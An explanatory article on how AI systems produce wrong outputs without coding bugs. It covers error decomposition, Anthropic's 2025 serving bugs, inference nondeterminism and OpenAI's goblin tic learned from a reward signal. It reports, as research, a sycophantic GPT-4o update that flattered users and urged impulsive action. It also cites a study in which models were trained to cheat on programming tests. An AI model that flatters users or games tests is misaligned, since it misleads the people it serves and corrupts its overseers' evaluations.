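# Wrong outputs from AI systems: where they come from when the code is correct, and why they cannot be ruled out

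## Wrong outputs, software bugs and the other sources of error

A wrong output of an AI system is an answer, prediction or action that is false or unsuitable for its purpose, whatever the cause. Some come from bugs, which are mistakes in code or configuration that make a system depart from its design. Many others occur even though the program runs exactly as written. The cause may then be the goal the developers set, the examples the system learned from, or a difference between those examples and the conditions in which people use it.

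Ellul, McCarthy and colleagues (2021), in *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, describe a bug in a trading algorithm that cost the financial company Knight Capital 460 million dollars in under an hour in 2012. They then consider an AI system with no bugs, which can still give wrong outputs. A program that sorts photographs of dogs by breed may assign a cat to a breed if it has no step that checks for a dog in the picture.

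### How a learned system differs from a written program

A programmer who writes a tax calculator turns the tax rules into instructions one by one. Those rules are the program's specification. A specification states what a system should do, in words, code, labels, tests or a reward (a score that a system earns for its behaviour). *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022), written for the US Navy, describes two checks that engineers can run once they have a specification. Verification compares the system's actual behaviour with the specification, and validation checks whether the specification captures what the people concerned want.

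Nobody has a complete list of rules for recognising spam, so the makers of a mail filter use a computer to derive a rule from examples. They start with data, say 50,000 old messages labelled "spam" or "wanted". They choose an objective, which is a quantity to raise or lower, such as the share of labels the filter gets wrong. They also choose a family of candidate rules, such as all rules that give each word a weight and add up the weights. In training, an algorithm searches this family automatically, changing the weights a little at a time to improve the objective. The final weights and the code that applies them make up the model, which is then used on new, unlabelled messages.

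Success on such new cases is called generalisation, and it is the makers' goal. A stored list of the 50,000 answers would score perfectly on the old messages but be useless on the next one, so practitioners usually distrust a model that reaches 100% accuracy.

No one in this procedure writes down which messages are spam. Kroll and Berzins say that the choice of data and objective implies the specification, and they ask what an engineer could then verify the system against. An engineer can check that the code carries out the training procedure faithfully, but this establishes nothing about the answers the resulting model gives.

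### A test for bugs

A bug is the cause of a wrong output if a flawless implementation of the same design would not have produced that output; otherwise, the error has another source.

Suppose a spam filter is designed to read the full text of each message, but a coding mistake cuts every message off after 200 characters. This is a bug, because correct code would remove the resulting errors. Now suppose the filter learns from labels that come from the "report spam" button, and people also press that button to get rid of newsletters they signed up for and that other subscribers still enjoy. The filter would learn to block newsletters even if its code were perfect. This is a specification error, which means the makers specified something different from what they wanted, so a filter that meets the specification gives a wrong output.

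A third kind of mistake can also occur when the code is correct. For example, much of the spam in a filter's training data might come from one advertising campaign whose subject lines were full of exclamation marks. The filter would then learn to weigh exclamation marks heavily and send birthday greetings to the junk folder, even though no such greeting was labelled as spam. This is an optimisation artefact, a behaviour that the training process produces or spreads although nobody intended it. Unlike blocking the newsletter, which agrees with what the makers stated, blocking the greetings agrees with nothing they stated or wanted.

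The test has limits. Training usually involves random choices, so two flawless runs can produce models that disagree about a particular message. It therefore makes more sense to compare the kinds of mistake the models make and how often they make them. The test also needs a design to refer to. If nobody decided how much of a message the filter should read, it is unclear whether the cut at 200 characters is a bug, and people can later argue for whichever answer suits them.

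Engineering standards offer a finer vocabulary, though not a settled one. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, follows the standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765:2017:

- An error is an erroneous state of the system, or a human action that produces an incorrect result.
- A fault is the manifestation of an error in the software.
- A failure is the loss of a system's ability to perform a required function, or its inability to perform within specified limits.

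In the case of the truncated messages, a programmer types 200 where the design has no limit (error), the line stays in the code (fault), and the filter eventually misclassifies a long message (failure). The blocked newsletter fits this chain much less well, because the filter is performing within the limits its makers specified. Khlaaf warns that the three terms have no consistent meaning across standards and domains, and statisticians also use "error" for the amount by which predictions differ from the true values. More broadly, Khlaaf argues that a system can meet its specification and still cause harm. Safety engineers call limits that can cause harm when nothing is broken "functional insufficiency".

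### Where the 4% comes from

Statisticians have a standard way to break down the error of a learned model. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, give the version that includes the cost of imperfect training. It compares four rules by their average error over all the cases that could arise:

- R₀ is the error of the best possible rule, given the information that the system receives.
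- R₁ is the error of the best rule in the chosen family.
- R₂ is the error of the rule in that family that fits the training examples best.
- R₃ is the error of the rule that training actually returns.

Then R₃ = R₀ + (R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂), since the middle terms cancel. The four parts are the irreducible error, the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimisation error. (Optimisation error, a shortfall in the search, has nothing to do with the optimisation artefacts above beyond the shared word.)

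Take an invented filter that misfiles 4% of messages, or 400 in every 10,000, and suppose someone knew how the parts add up.

| Part of the error | Share of messages | Meaning | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible | 1.0% | The text does not settle the answer | Other inputs, such as whether the recipient knows the sender |
| Approximation | 0.8% | No rule in the family expresses the answer | A richer family |
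| Estimation | 1.5% | Too few examples to find the family's best rule | More data, or a smaller family |
| Optimisation | 0.7% | Training stops short of the best fit | More computing time, or a better algorithm |

Some of the error is irreducible. For example, if a shop sends everyone the same advertisement and seven in ten recipients want it, any rule that uses only the text must treat every copy the same way. The best such rule delivers every copy and is wrong for three in ten recipients.

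Longer training can bring the filter from 4.0% to 3.3% at best. More data reduces the error slowly. For rules built from *d* adjustable weights and *n* examples, the simplest bound that Bottou and Bousquet quote for the estimation error shrinks with the square root of *d*/*n*, though they note that it is often pessimistic. If the filter followed that bound, four times as many labelled messages would halve the estimation error and leave a total of 3.25%. A richer family of rules can even increase the total error. It might cut the approximation error to 0.2%, but fitting many more weights to the same 50,000 messages might raise the estimation error to 2.3%. The total would then be 4.2%, up from 4.0%. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) notes that, with fixed computing resources, a larger family can also raise the optimisation error.

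Bottou and Bousquet show that when computing time is the limiting factor, stopping the search early can give better results than searching for an exact solution, because the algorithm can process more examples in the time saved.

A real developer sees only the 4%, not the parts that make it up. Those parts are differences between averages, so nobody can assign each of the 400 misfiled messages to one of the four, and R₀ is unknown outside invented examples and laboratory set-ups. In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) built such a set-up, using a task with two classes, a curved boundary between them and known true probabilities. They trained a small neural network, which could represent the curve, and a logistic regression, which can only draw a straight line. As the number of examples grew, the network's predicted probabilities approached the true ones. The logistic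 regression's predictions stopped getting closer, and a gap remained however much data was added.

Their second experiment bears more directly on the word "irreducible". Networks with only one or two internal units stayed far from the truth even with 20,000 examples, and their predictions were more uncertain than the task warranted. Someone who knew only that more data did not help would have attributed this excess uncertainty to noise in the data, but it disappeared in wider networks. With only 200 examples, however, the widest networks became overconfident, and networks of medium width came closest to the truth. Alamri and colleagues conclude that it is not enough to ask whether an uncertainty is reducible, because the answer depends on which resource is increased. This was a toy problem, but the logic also applies to the filter, whose "irreducible" 1.0% is irreducible only for a system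 that reads just the text.

### Two sources that the breakdown leaves out

This division into four parts assumes that the objective is correct. Suppose that 300 of every 10,000 messages are newsletters that their readers want but that the labels call spam. A filter with zero error by the labels would still misfile those 300. More data, a richer family and longer training would help it copy the labels more exactly, including the wrong ones. The button press is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters, and only changing the labels or the objective would correct the error.

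The formula also assumes that the training examples and the future cases come from the same source in the same proportions. Spammers change their wording, and a filter that misfiled 4% of messages in January may misfile 9% by July. Training on newer messages would help until the wording changes again, but adding more from January would not. Kroll and Berzins therefore hold that any claim to have validated such a system needs a time limit. They also describe systems that alter their own conditions of use. If a program recommends certain steps for servicing an engine, technicians follow them, the records then show that these steps come before successful repairs, and the program recommends them more strongly. A quicker repair that nobody tries never enters the data. Inputs of a kind the designers did not foresee are a more severe form of the same problem. A classifier with a fixed list of categories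 must get such an input wrong unless the designers have provided a workable "none of the above", which is why the cat was labelled as a breed of dog.

### "Unavoidable" as a fact and as an excuse

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in societies that rely on computers: many people contribute to a system, so blame is hard to place; people treat bugs as inevitable; they blame the computer; and software companies own their products while disclaiming liability for them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, 2022) restates the argument about bugs. Blame requires that someone caused the harm through a faulty action. Once people describe bugs as a natural hazard of programming, a harmful mistake no longer looks like anyone's faulty action. It becomes, in Nissenbaum's words, the "consequence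 of a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable". She counts mistakes in modelling and design as bugs, so the argument covers much more than coding errors.

If software bugs are bound to occur, that is a reason to keep a machine's other safety features. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients overdoses in the 1980s. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25*, a teaching case, lists two prominent software errors and a failed microswitch, but also reports that the machine had fewer safety features than earlier versions.

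Cooper and colleagues observe that which errors count as inevitable changes over time. Better debugging tools have turned some once-excusable bugs into negligence. But they concede that the claim that certain errors are inherent is more plausible for a statistical system, such as one built with machine learning, than it was for the software of 1996. They still see room for developers to evade responsibility, whether or not a system performs as promised. Their example is a hypothetical program that detects skin cancer with a promised accuracy of 94%. While it performs as promised, its developers can call every missed cancer an expected error. If accuracy drops well below 94%, the developers can blame a bug and avoid mentioning negligence or a change in the patients.

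Researchers disagree about whether anyone can trace such errors. *LAAF* (2026), a review of accountability for language models, says that these models' errors emerge from training on vast and varied text, and that engineers cannot locate and patch them the way they patch a bug. Cooper and colleagues consider tracing harms from reused pre-trained components a technical challenge that people can meet. Even if the first view is right, it concerns repair after the fact, and responsibility also depends on what people knew and controlled beforehand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, most accounts of moral responsibility require a causal connection with some control over the outcome, and the ability to foresee consequences. A developer who has measured an error rate of 4% knows before release that the system will get about 400 in 10,000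 messages wrong, but cannot know which ones.

Calling an error "unavoidable" is incomplete without specifying the inputs, the model, the amount of data and the budget. Sometimes these details leave little room for dispute, as with the advertisement that seven people in ten want, or the theorem that certain language models must invent some facts. In other cases they reveal a decision to save money, or to release a system despite a known error rate. Product law can avoid the issue because its test can be whether a product offers the safety that people are entitled to expect, regardless of whether it has a bug. Outside product law, the question remains whether a developer who uses the word is describing a fact about the task or excusing a choice.

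## Claude's degraded answers in 2025: software bugs and rounding

In August and September 2025, three software bugs made Claude, Anthropic's language model, give worse answers than it was designed to give. The fullest account is Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September. All three bugs were in the systems that serve the model to users, not in what the model had learned. They count as bugs because a flawless implementation of the same model would not have made these errors.

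Two of the faults concern the step that turns a model's calculations into text. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each position, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A separate program, the sampler, then picks a token at random according to those probabilities, and the model uses the lengthened text to calculate probabilities for the next position. Raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be picked, while at zero the sampler always picks the most probable token. Anthropic's sampler also excludes very unlikely tokens, keeping only the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.99.

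### Misrouted requests and stray Thai

The first bug appeared on 5 August. Anthropic had configured some servers for an upcoming version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens at once. Some short requests went to those servers by mistake and got worse answers. At first this happened to 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August the engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which unintentionally sent more short requests to the million-token servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%.

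The harm was uneven because a user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so someone who was sent to a wrong server was likely to stay there. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to a wrong server, while others saw nothing unusual. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September.

The second bug was a wrong setting that went live on 25 August on servers with TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. The answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and some code had obvious syntax errors. The engineers reversed the change on 2 September.

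### How the most probable token disappeared

The third bug's history goes back further, to December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers noticed that the sampler on TPUs sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, when it should have picked that token. They added a workaround and later traced the problem to rounding.

Claude's models calculate token probabilities in a 16-bit format, which keeps between two and three significant decimal digits. The TPU's processor works natively with 32-bit numbers, which keep about seven. The compiler, the program that translates the engineers' code into instructions for the chip, may therefore convert some operations to 32 bits to save time. Two operations that should agree on the most probable token can then work at different precisions. A simplified, invented example shows how the token gets lost:

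1. The model gives token A a probability of 0.4010 and token B a probability of 0.4004. All other tokens are far behind.
2. One operation compares the two at 32 bits. A is ahead, so the operation discards B.
3. Another operation compares them at 16 bits. Around 0.4 this format has the values 0.40039 and 0.40234 and nothing in between, so both probabilities round to 0.40039. The rule for ties happens to favour B, so the operation discards A.
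4. Both leading tokens are gone, and the sampler picks from the rest.

On 26 August 2025 Anthropic deployed a rewritten sampler that removed this mismatch. The engineers believed they had fixed the root cause, so they also removed the December workaround. This exposed a second fault, which the workaround had hidden for eight months. To save time, the sampler used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, which was supposed to risk mistakes only among the least probable ones. A compiler bug sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (a batch is the group of requests that a server processes together).

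Of the two faults, only the faulty approximation was a bug in the compiler. Converting operations to 32 bits was documented compiler behaviour, controlled by a setting that is on by default, so in that case the compiler was working as designed and only Anthropic's sampler was not. Anthropic replaced the approximation with an exact search and accepted what it called a minor loss of efficiency. The engineers could have prevented this error by making the change earlier, because the exact search had become much more efficient since they first rejected it, but they discovered this only while investigating.

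### Why the evaluations missed it

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its evaluations, test tasks with known answers, had not detected the problem. Anthropic gives several reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so one wrong token may not affect the final result. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that contained errors. The bugs had different symptoms on different platforms, and turning on debugging tools could make the third bug appear or disappear. Anthropic also concedes that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

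Suppose half of the misrouted requests failed when they would otherwise have succeeded. At 0.8% misrouting, the success rate would fall by 0.4 percentage points. Nobody would notice this in a test of 1,000 tasks with a success rate around 80%, because chance alone typically moves the result by about 1.3 points. At 16% misrouting, the drop would be 8 points, which such a test would show clearly if it ran on the servers that customers were using. Noise is therefore a fair explanation for why the problem was missed in the first three weeks, but a poor one for 31 August. Anthropic has since said that it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

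Complaints that a model has got worse are often wrong, which is why the programmer Simon Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, found Anthropic's first admission notable. It concerned a fault that had affected Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours. Customers learned the scale of the other problems slowly. On 9 September, Anthropic reported in its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), that the problems affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. It published the 16% figure eight days later.

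### Later complaints, and causes that were not bugs

Complaints about Claude Code returned in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, dated 23 April, traces them to three changes, only one of which contained a coding mistake.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before answering, because long waits made the program look frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, the change had made results slightly worse and waits much shorter. Users preferred the better results, and Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April. On 16 April it added a line to the model's standing instructions that limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. Flawless code would not have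 prevented either problem. The first was a deliberate trade-off, and the second was a specification error, because Anthropic asked for short answers but wanted short answers that were just as good.

The actual bug was in a change made on 26 March. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, the program was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once. Instead it deleted reasoning again at every turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Anthropic later had two of its own models review the faulty code together with the related code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. Cooper and colleagues argue that better debugging tools turn excusable bugs into negligence, which may soon apply to bugs of this kind. Anthropic reset all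 subscribers' usage limits in April 2026, whereas its account of the 2025 faults mentions no compensation.

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its programming tool. The Codex team's report, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), describes several small causes and no single large one. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and OpenAI removed it. Quality also fell when the program summarised a long conversation several times to make room for more. A bug in the sampling code made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team also found two superfluous line breaks in the text that reached the model, and concluded that they did no harm. Misrouting seems to have occurred at OpenAI too. In August 2026 a ChatGPT subscriber wrote in a forum post, *Why is GPT-5.6 failing long-context tasks?*, that the company had acknowledged mistakenly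 sending about 3% of certain requests to a smaller model.

### Why the order of a sum matters

Anthropic's third bug depended on batch size, so the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. Batch size can also change a model's answers when there is no bug, because of how computers round numbers.

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point. Suppose a program uses a format with three significant digits to add 1,230, 4, 3 and 3. The exact sum is 1,240.

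- Adding from left to right, 1,230 + 4 is 1,234, which rounds to 1,230. Adding 3 gives 1,233, which again rounds to 1,230, and the last 3 disappears in the same way. The result is 1,230.
- Adding in two halves, 1,230 + 4 again rounds to 1,230, but 3 + 3 is 6. Then 1,230 + 6 is 1,236, which rounds to 1,240.

Real formats keep more digits but have the same weakness. On an ordinary computer, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Horace He discusses this example in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. He also added eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

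A language model performs a huge number of these sums, and the order of addition depends on how busy the server is. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a graphics processor that has two computing units and must add up rows of four numbers. If there is only one row, the software gives half of it to each unit so that neither is idle, then combines the two partial sums. If there are four rows, each unit takes whole rows and adds up each one from left to right. With the numbers above, a user would get 1,240 from a quiet server and 1,230 from a busy one.

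Many engineers had a different explanation. They thought that the units of a graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order and add their results as they finish. Thinking Machines tested this by running the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, and the results were identical to the last bit. A server returns identical answers when it receives exactly the same set of requests, but a user controls only one request in the set, and other users send the rest.

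None of this is a bug by the usual test, because two correct implementations of the same model can add numbers in different orders unless the design specifies the order.

### A thousand identical requests

The rounding differences are tiny and usually don't change which token is chosen, but they can when two tokens are almost equally probable. Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large model with freely available weights. The temperature was zero, so in theory every answer should have been the same. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times.

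All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to and including the statement that Feynman was born on 11 May 1918. Starting at the 103rd token, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 gave it as "New York City". The answers diverged further after that because each new token depends on all the earlier ones.

Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured this branching with 350 requests to a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each request alone, then ran all of them again under realistic load. The two versions of an answer often agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, usually almost none of their tokens matched at the same position.

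The remedy is to add the numbers in every sum in an order that doesn't depend on the batch. When Thinking Machines replaced the relevant routines with ones that do this, all 1,000 answers were identical.

### What repeatable answers cost

A fixed order prevents the software from choosing the fastest way to divide up the work. When Thinking Machines tested speed with a smaller Qwen model, the standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 answers. The first repeatable version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42. The company had made little effort to optimise the repeatable software.

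Later measurements on other systems found larger slowdowns in some conditions. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests at once on SGLang, a widely used serving program, and measured a total output of 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower routines, and output fell to about 415 tokens per second. Zhao and colleagues found losses of up to 74%.

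Both groups propose faster methods. Gond and colleagues generate text the fast way, then recalculate it in stretches with a fixed order of addition, and go back whenever a token differs. They recalculate only the requests that need repeatability. Zhao and colleagues keep the fast routines but always give them a batch of the same size, filling empty places with dummy tokens. This raised output by 15% to 324% compared with fixed-order routines, but it wastes most of the computation when few requests are running, so it suits large offline jobs better than a chatbot at a quiet hour.

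Software advertised as giving repeatable answers may also fail to do so in some conditions. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the repeatable modes of SGLang and vLLM, another common serving program. They varied the batch, how the server divided up a long prompt, and whether it reused stored calculations. Most configurations passed every comparison with the model Llama 3.1 8B, but all of them showed mismatches in each type of test with Gemma 3 4B. Qin and colleagues do not call these mismatches bugs, because nobody had defined what repeatability requires of a whole system. They supply a definition and a serving program with a computer-checked proof that it meets the definition. The program passed all 5,488 of their comparisons, though it runs more slowly than the standard modes of SGLang and vLLM. If a provider promises to meet such a definition, a mismatch that would otherwise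 be harmless variation counts as a bug.

### Repeatable and still wrong

Qin and colleagues point out that their definition does not require the output to be correct. A model that always said Feynman was born in Boston would be perfectly repeatable but wrong. Outputs can also vary without being wrong. The two versions of his birthplace are both true, since Queens is part of New York City. Repeatability does help engineers find errors, because they can reproduce a bad answer and examine it, which Anthropic's engineers struggled to do in 2025.

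*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how often and how consistently current models are right. The test, from Google, has 544 short tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The tasks form 136 families of four close variants. Each of 18 models attempted every task six times, and the researchers used the results to calculate three rates: how often a single attempt is right, how often four attempts at the same task are all right, and how often all 16 attempts are right when a model tries each task in a family four times.

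| Model | One attempt | Four attempts at one task | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but averaged only 86% when all 16 in a family had to be right. Part of this drop is arithmetic, since one error in 16 fails the whole family. On average, about half of the shortfall came from tasks that a model got wrong in all six attempts, and the other half from tasks that it got right only some of the time. Nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were on tasks that it got wrong every time. It was right at least once in four attempts on 97.9% of tasks, and right all four times on 97.5%.

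Kelly and colleagues used each provider's standard temperature, so the inconsistent answers reflect deliberate randomness as well as rounding. Setting the temperature to zero and fixing the order of addition would make a model give the same answer on every attempt. If a model now gets a task right five times in six, it would then get it either always right or always wrong, and these changes don't guarantee that it would be right.

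The scores do not measure performance in everyday use, because the researchers kept only tasks on which at least one of several earlier models had failed. Individual volunteers working without tools also made mistakes, solving 90.8% of the original tasks from which the researchers made the variants. Nobody tested whether the same person would succeed 16 times in a row.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. Giving a model more time to reason helped far more with text than with pictures. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning setting from low to high increased its rate of fully correct families from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, and from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

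## OpenAI's goblins: habits that training adds unasked

In November 2025, soon after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI started checking its models for verbal tics. A safety researcher had come across a few goblins and gremlins in ChatGPT's answers and asked colleagues to count those words too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. Most were metaphors, such as a "little goblin" in an otherwise ordinary answer. The model had picked up the habit in training, unlike Claude's stray Thai words, which came from a wrong setting on some servers.

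OpenAI was not especially alarmed at first. A few months later, with GPT-5.4, mentions of the creatures became much more common, and a second investigation found that they were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy came with instructions to act as a playful and enthusiastic mentor. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin".

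Responses with the Nerdy personality made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. An average Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many mentions as an average response without that personality ((66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5)). Still, a third of the mentions were in answers to people who had not chosen Nerdy.

### How a reward changes a model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. The process starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good example answers written by people or by existing models. In reinforcement learning, the next step, the model writes responses to a prompt, the responses get scores from one or more reward signals, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make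 high-scoring responses more likely. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct, and another whether users like it. The choice of signals and their relative importance shape how the finished model behaves.

A rating usually applies to a whole response. If the better-rated responses happen to share a word, training makes that word more likely along with everything else in them.

To find the source of the goblins, OpenAI compared responses to the same task with and without the creatures. The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the responses with creatures higher, and did so in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI does not say how large the advantage was, but even a tiny one can be enough for training to produce the habit.

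### What a bonus of 0.05 can do

In an invented example, a user asks why a program crashes at midnight. Answer A attributes the crash to a wrong time setting. Answer B gives the same explanation but calls the setting "a little goblin". The reward signal is 8.00 points for A and 8.05 for B. The model at first writes B once for every 1,000 times it writes A, and each round of training multiplies the ratio of B to A by 1.001.

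| Rounds of training | Share of answers with a goblin |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 5,000 | 12.9% |
| 7,000 | 52.2% |
| 10,000 | 95.6% |

A tester who read 100 answers after 1,000 rounds would have about a three-in-four chance of seeing no goblin. After 10,000 rounds, nearly every answer would have one, even though the bonus never grew.

Real training is less regular. Some methods rescale the ratings of answers to the same prompt, so a lead of 0.05 can count as much as a lead of 5 if nothing else separates the answers. Developers also often limit the change by adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With the standard penalty, weighted by β, the odds settle at the starting odds times e^(0.05/β). If β is 0.01, that factor is about 148, and the share of answers with goblins stops rising at about 13%.

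Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for such small preferences in people. They had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one trained on human feedback and one not, continue almost 10,000 medical abstracts. The trained version used "nuanced" about 84 times as often. They then showed people pairs of abstracts that were similar in length and content, one with many of the words that the trained version used more often and one with few. People chose the abstract with more of these words in 52.4% of 4,039 ratings.

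That preference is slight, and it is probably slighter still for any single word, because the pairs were chosen to differ in many of them. The experiment shows that raters can have the kind of bias the explanation needs, but it doesn't prove that feedback caused the whole increase, since the two versions of Llama also differed in other parts of their training. Such habits can also spread to people who never use the model. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review of research on language and perception, reports that "delve" and other words that ChatGPT overuses became abruptly more common in podcasts and academic talks after its release.

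### How the goblins got into GPT-5.5

The reward applied only when the model was using the Nerdy personality. During training, however, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without it. OpenAI describes a feedback loop:

1. The reward signal favours playful answers.
2. Some of the playful answers that earn high ratings contain a goblin.
3. Training makes these answers more likely, so the model writes more goblins in its later practice answers.
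4. Developers use some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. A model that imitates these examples becomes more inclined to write about goblins, and its own answers can become examples in turn.

Fine-tuning on such examples can pass the habit to a model that never receives the original reward. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

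OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. OpenAI also removed the faulty reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause, and removing a personality option does not change what a model has already learned. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality in GPT-5.5, yet the model mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

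As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", or other creatures, unless they are clearly relevant. This suppressed the habit without removing it. OpenAI also published a command that deletes the instruction, for users who liked the goblins.

### A wrong reward and an unwanted spread

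The first of two separate problems was a specification error. OpenAI wanted playful language, but its reward signal gave higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures, so a Nerdy answer full of goblins matched what the signal rewarded. A better signal would have prevented this.

The spread to other answers was an optimisation artefact, because nobody had asked for goblins there, even by mistake. A perfect reward for the Nerdy style might not have prevented it, since the playfulness could have spread too. If the habit had stayed where OpenAI rewarded it, 97.5% of responses would have been unaffected. Neither fault was a bug, because flawless code would have produced the same goblins from the same rewards and data.

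Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied when such habits spread. They trained copies of two small models to say "goblin", each under one of 15 standing instructions, then tested each copy under the others. They did the same with flattery, short reasoning and programs that cheat on tests, for a total of 120 trained copies. A habit learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while habits learned under some more unusual instructions rarely appeared under others. Habits generally spread further when the instruction kept the model closer to its default character, as measured by its internal activity before training. The correlation was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

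They also tested this by first training a model to answer under a playful instruction as it would with no instruction, then teaching it a habit under the playful instruction. The first step reduced the gap between how often the habit appeared under that instruction and under others from 26.0 to 5.6 percentage points for flattery, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins. These models learned from examples that all contained the habit, whereas OpenAI's models learned from rewards and then from recycled answers, so the results may not apply exactly to OpenAI's models.

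Developers may be able to confine a habit. When Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's default character during reinforcement learning, cheating on programming tests fell from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every instruction they tried, and the models kept their gains in accuracy.

But preventing trained habits from spreading at all would also block the spread that developers rely on. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, rewarded an open model for traits such as truthfulness in some kinds of situation, and its behaviour also improved in situations the training had not covered. The effect was much weaker in the other models they tried. A developer who wants honesty to spread, but not the goblin habit, needs to know in advance which habits the rewards reinforce.

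### The flattering update of April 2025

A year before the goblin report, a similar process produced a more harmful habit. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

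The update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways of using memory and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A thumbs-down often means that something went wrong with an answer, but people sometimes give a thumbs-up because an answer agrees with them. The rating is therefore a proxy for quality, just as a click on "report spam" is a proxy for whether a message is spam.

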